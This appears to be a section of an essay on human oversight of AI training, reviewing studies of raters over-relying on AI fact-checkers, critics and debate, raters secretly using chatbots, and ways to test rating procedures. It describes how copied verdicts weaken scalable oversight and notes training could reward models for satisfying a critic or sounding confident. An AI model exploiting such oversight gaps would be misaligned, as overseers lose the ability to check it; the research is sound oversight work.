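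Copied ratings can still be accurate. Some developers openly train on AI ratings, and where the AI judges better than people do, copying its ratings raises the average quality of the data. But a company that paid for human ratings could have gotten the same ones directly from the AI, and it may wrongly believe that a person would have caught the AI's mistakes.

AI critiques and debate are forms of scalable oversight, the supervision of AI on tasks too hard or too numerous for people to check unaided. An AI critic reads an answer and lists its possible faults for the rater. This method assumes that raters can recognise a valid criticism even when they could not have found the fault themselves. If raters simply repeat the critic, their ratings will reproduce its errors, both the faults it invents and those it misses, and training will teach the model to satisfy the critic.

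In debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. The method works only if true arguments tend to persuade the judge more than false ones. If the judge guesses which answer the AI would have given on its own and picks that, the verdict is the same as if there had been no debate. If the judge favours the more confident speaker, training rewards the AIs for sounding confident.

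### What happens when raters see the AI's view

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, tested several ways to help raters judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. They built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a judgment. On its own, it judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters working alone. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of the raters.

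The researchers focused on those 280 sentences because human judgment could add the most there. They gave different parts of the fact-checker's output to separate groups, which averaged 72 raters each.

| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgment | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
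| Opposing arguments (debate) | No significant change | No significant change |

Raters who saw the AI's judgment and reasoning followed it whether it was right or wrong, just as doctors followed wrong advice in the clinical trials. Their gains and losses largely cancelled out, so their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Showing raters only the evidence, which left them to reach their own conclusion, was the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy.

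Debate caused no over-reliance, but it didn't help either, and Jain and colleagues suspect raters may have ignored the arguments. Their debates were short, with one written case for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", so the result is weak evidence about longer debates in which each side answers the other. They also summarise earlier research in which debate helped only when the debaters knew something the judge did not.

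Evidence for critiques is also mixed. According to Jain and colleagues, an AI critic called CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the critic alone. A rater who doesn't improve on the critic's accuracy may be deferring to it, or may be correcting some of its errors while introducing as many new ones.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested other kinds of help in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using a wider range of questions that included science problems, long documents and attempts by an AI to deceive. On 122 questions where the model GPT-5-mini had low confidence, they showed raters its two most likely answers, with explanations. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the AI's preferred answer was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due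 to chance.

The AI was right on only 38% of these questions, but about two thirds of the overall improvement came from them. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance. It is a milder problem than in the fact-checking study, because these raters did no worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. But they also tended to stick with the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

Xu and colleagues also had the AI split questions into parts, ask people about the parts where it was unsure, and combine the answers. This avoided the lopsided pattern. In one passage they attribute this to raters not seeing the AI's answers, but elsewhere they say raters did see its proposed answers to the parts, so the reason is unclear. The method raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and lowered it by 41.7 points on a set of graduate-level science questions.

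Splitting the task into smaller questions did not improve the detection of deception. Given a suspicious conversation about gardening, the AI wrote questions about gardening, but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. A rater could answer every question correctly without considering that AI's behavior, just as a referee could check every sentence of a draft without noticing that it leaves out a document.

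### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

Giving evaluators more time to investigate does not necessarily help them catch an AI's errors. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes on online research. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The same thing happened with a later group who were offered a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

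GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. The freelancers who saw its answers scored 74%, and those who also received AI-written suggestions about what to research scored 73%. Someone who copied every answer would have scored 75% in a few minutes, so a rater's total score can't show whether the rater did any work. Another ten people researched the questions without seeing AI answers and averaged 73%. Two of them outscored all 106 people who had seen the answers. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answers lowered scores, but the result is a reason to have some raters work without them.

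Opposing arguments may offer some protection. In a separate experiment, Recchia and colleagues let 192 people question GPT-3.5. Those who had first read its arguments for both possible answers were more accurate where it was wrong, though not overall. This looks more favourable to debate than the fact-checking result, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, and participants could also cross-examine the model. Some caught it contradicting itself, which would be less likely with a stronger model or one that deliberately kept its lies consistent.

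### Raters who ask another AI

In these experiments the researchers chose what AI help people saw, but paid raters can also open a chatbot in another window. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI contractors have lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (Tech Times UK, 2026) adds that agencies managing more than 10,000 contractors audit them for this. The firings show that some contractors use AI this way, but not how many others do so without being caught.

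Estimates mostly come from surveys and writing tasks. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, had used AI to summarise texts. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 Americans in the summer of 2025 and found signs of AI use in over 80% of responses on Mechanical Turk but under 10% on Prolific, a competing platform. When they asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, they found no sign that anyone did. The researchers relied on clues such as pasted text and could not confirm who had used AI.

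Those percentages don't apply directly to preference ratings, where a rater may only need to click a button. Raters have little reason to consult a chatbot when choosing between two short answers, but they have a strong reason when comparing two long computer programs. Professional raters also have more to lose than someone filling in a five-minute survey.

Researchers who suspect AI use often can't prove it. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers reported seeing AI-generated ones. Of those 44, 17 had rejected submissions, even though the signs of AI use were often impossible to verify.

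Some projects, such as *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which built reward models, let human annotators consult search engines and leading chatbots under strict guidelines. This may well produce better labels than a ban that nobody can enforce. But calling those labels "human-verified" implies that a person exercised independent judgment, as the signature on a Nevada ruling does, and requires the same evidence.

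Copied verdicts can also distort the tests that developers use to measure a model. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) had 410 people label texts, some of them with AI suggestions. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but they made them more confident and moved their labels towards the AI's. When the researchers used the assisted labels as the answer key, the AI's F1 score rose by as much as 0.56 on some labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose because the suggestions had moved the answer key closer to the AI's own labels, not because the AI had improved.

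### The case for testing the whole procedure

The warehouse worker needs to know about one ruling, but training depends on the pattern in thousands of verdicts, so developers don't have to certify any single one. They can instead test the whole procedure, meaning the raters, the help they receive and the rule for combining their answers. The test uses questions whose answers the developers know and the raters don't. If raters defer too readily, they will do badly on the questions the AI gets wrong, and the developers can change the procedure and test it again.

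In the fact-checking study, for example, Jain and colleagues had reliable labels for every sentence, so they could discover that evidence helped raters and that adding a judgment misled them. They then accepted the AI's verdict where it was confident and used a majority vote of raters given evidence for the rest. This procedure labeled 91.3% of all the sentences correctly, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. They could measure this gain without knowing how carefully each rater read each sentence.

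The same approach can extend to questions that raters can't answer themselves. In "sandwiching", non-experts supervise a model on questions that experts can answer, and the experts' answers show how well the non-experts did. When Bowman and colleagues tried this in 2022, people who consulted a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. A defender can add that it doesn't matter if raters sometimes accept an answer without much thought, as long as they follow the AI when it is right and resist it often enough when it is wrong.

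Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, turn this reply into a statistical procedure for deciding whether a company can rely on an AI system and its human reviewers. The company runs the AI on sample cases, chooses a rule for sending some of them to a person, and fixes the rule. It then tests the combined system on new cases with known answers. The system qualifies only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its accuracy reaches the target. The accuracy of the whole is

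*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *v*

where *c* is the share of cases the AI handles alone, *a* is its accuracy on them, and *v* is the accuracy of the cases that go through human review.

Chatrath and colleagues applied the method to 750 audits of patient records. Two AI systems had almost the same accuracy on their own, 72.8% and 72.5%. One needed human review in 39.2% of cases to reach a target of 76%, and the other in 29.6%, because they differed in how well their stated confidence identified their mistakes. Testing the whole procedure revealed a difference that a test of the AI alone would have missed.

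However, the method lets a company either measure *v* or assume it. Suppose the AI handles 70% of cases alone, gets 80% of them right, and would get 55% of the rest right. Ignoring the margin for chance, the system reaches 76% accuracy if reviewers raise *v*, the accuracy on the remaining cases, to 67%. If they approve whatever the AI wrote, *v* stays at 55% and the system reaches 72.5%, the same as without reviewers. A company that assumed careful review would then overstate the system's reliability. Chatrath and colleagues partly address this by calculating the lowest value of *v* at which a system still qualifies, which gives an auditor a definite figure to test.

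### When nobody knows the answer

Testing people on questions with known answers supports a claim about other questions only if they find errors equally well in both. This is hard to establish because questions with known answers are ones that somebody could already settle. Ability can vary widely even within a topic. A majority vote of unaided people was right 83.3% of the time on one deception test used by Xu and colleagues and 42.2% of the time on another. A developer who had validated majority voting on the first test would have greatly overestimated its accuracy on the second.

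A developer can reduce this risk by testing on increasingly difficult questions and checking how quickly the catch rate falls. If the rate hardly changes over a wide range of difficulty, it is reasonable to rely on it for somewhat harder questions. If it falls steadily, the test average will overstate how well the procedure works on harder material. Experts can also spend weeks settling a few of the questions whose answers are unknown after the raters have judged them, which gives a small but much more relevant sample.

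Some ratings have no correct answer. When a company asks which of two condolence letters people would rather receive, it wants to know the raters' own preferences. Jain and colleagues give this as one reason why AI will not make human raters unnecessary. But this is also the kind of rating where it is hardest to notice that a rater has copied a chatbot's choice, because there is no answer key to check it against.

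### When the model is better than its judges

The reply is harder to apply when models are stronger. Across most of the questions used by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and a majority vote of unaided people was right 49.9% of the time. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have raised accuracy to about 78%. The best rule the researchers found reached 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The AI's confidence did not show where people could correct it. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

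GPT-5-mini is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, and the raters were members of the public. Experts would do better on the science questions, but stronger models make fewer errors for them to find. Recchia and colleagues re-examined Bowman's encouraging result and found a similar limit. On the knowledge questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This suggests that many did well by answering what they already knew and otherwise accepting the model's answer. That strategy works less well as models become able to answer nearly every question their judges can.

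Questions with known answers also become less informative about the judges as the AI gets more accurate. Xu and colleagues left one set of factual questions out of their main analysis because the AI got 98.3% of them right, missing only three of 180 test questions. A rater who copied every AI answer would have scored 98.3%, and three errors are too few to establish how often a careful rater would catch one. To measure that rate to within about ten percentage points, a developer needs roughly 100 wrong answers. At 98.3% accuracy, the developer would have to use about 6,000 questions to find that many, or plant them.

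### When there is more to review

A procedure can also pass its test and then fail because people have less time for each item. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI. By April 2026 the company had roughly met that goal. Engineers were submitting 3.1 times as many code changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

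The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Automated AI reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. The table converts the human shares into counts, starting from 100 changes in early 2025 and assuming the earlier percentages apply to that period.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted | 100 | 310 |
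| Changes a person commented on | 39 | 65 |
| Changes no person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

The company's staff were therefore doing more commented reviews, even as unreviewed changes increased ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The unchanged number of comments under twice the load suggests that reviewers had reached the limit of their attention, although an approval without comment may still follow careful reading.

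At the company, the share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, and engineers who submitted AI-written changes were no more likely to follow them with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch. He and colleagues accept these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they point out that such measures miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. They studied one enthusiastic company, although developers elsewhere describe similar pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that developers who had adopted AI review reported no less difficulty keeping up. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites research in which people judged AI code by whether it was readable, looked plausible or passed its tests, rather than by whether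 it was correct.

The same arithmetic applies to rating work. Raters in the main fact-checking experiments completed about 14 sentences an hour, or about one every four minutes. If a company validated its procedure at that pace and then doubled the workload without hiring more raters, they would have about two minutes per sentence, and the test result would no longer apply. Thorough research costs much more. Recchia and colleagues paid $17.50 per question for about 20 minutes' work. At that rate, a million verdicts would cost $17.5 million and take more than 300,000 hours.

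Companies will probably respond as the software firm did and give most of the judging to AI. They would still need some human verdicts to train and test the AI judges. Each human verdict then influences many automated ones, so a copied verdict does more damage than it did when people rated everything themselves.

### Checks that carry over to rating work

Planted errors are the method that transfers best to AI training, and they are easier to use here than in a benefits office because no claimant is waiting for a decision. Some of them should come with AI help that overlooks the error. The errors must be ones that current models miss, because a question that a chatbot answers correctly can't catch a rater who copies it. The company must therefore replace them as models improve. Xu and Malkin note that AI passes ordinary attention checks, arguably better than people do, so a rater who relies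 on a chatbot may look unusually conscientious.

Withholding AI help at random is also simple, since raters don't need to know that others saw more. If the company already knows the correct answers, it can measure how far the help moves raters towards the AI's mistakes. On questions of taste, it can at least measure the shift towards the AI's preferences. A sealed first verdict works too, if raters have to read the answers they're judging to give one.

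Companies often collect several ratings of the same answer, so a blind second reader is already routine. But agreement between raters is weak evidence of independent judgment if they may have consulted the same chatbot. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose a way to distinguish agreement due to the raters' own judgment from agreement due to a shared chatbot, without knowing any correct answers. The company has an AI rate the same comparisons, then looks within groups of comparisons that received the same AI verdict.

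Suppose the AI prefers answer A in 100 comparisons, A is actually better in 60 of them, and honest raters are right 80% of the time. Two honest raters will agree 68% of the time when they judge the same comparison, but only 51% of the time when one rater's verdict is matched with the other's verdict on a different comparison. The 17-point gap shows that both are responding to something in the answers that the AI's verdict doesn't capture. A rater who copies the AI always chooses A and agrees with an honest rater 56% of the time whether the verdicts are on the same comparison or different ones, so the gap is zero.

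Zhang and colleagues tested this on 10,461 preference comparisons, replacing some of the real raters with simulated cheats, including some who copied GPT-4. Their score had an average AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.70 for the best alternatives. Some genuine raters still scored lower than the average cheat, so a low score should prompt a closer look rather than a dismissal. The method works best when the company guesses which model the cheats are using. It also can't reliably catch a rater who forms an opinion and then defers to the AI, which is the usual form of over-reliance.

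Activity logs can help find raters who never formed an opinion. A rater who compares two 500-word answers in five seconds hasn't read them, and pasted text or repeated switching between windows is a reason to ask questions. However, the window log won't show a rater using a chatbot on a second device. Edit traces and AI-text detectors are of little use when the rater's whole verdict is one click. Requiring written reasons would provide text to examine, but raters could use a chatbot to write those too.

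Companies should repeat these tests whenever the raters, the model or the workload changes. When Jain and colleagues reran their experiment with more practised raters, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing raters quoted evidence, which had helped before, no longer made a detectable difference. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, judgment and confidence now made them less accurate than they were without help.
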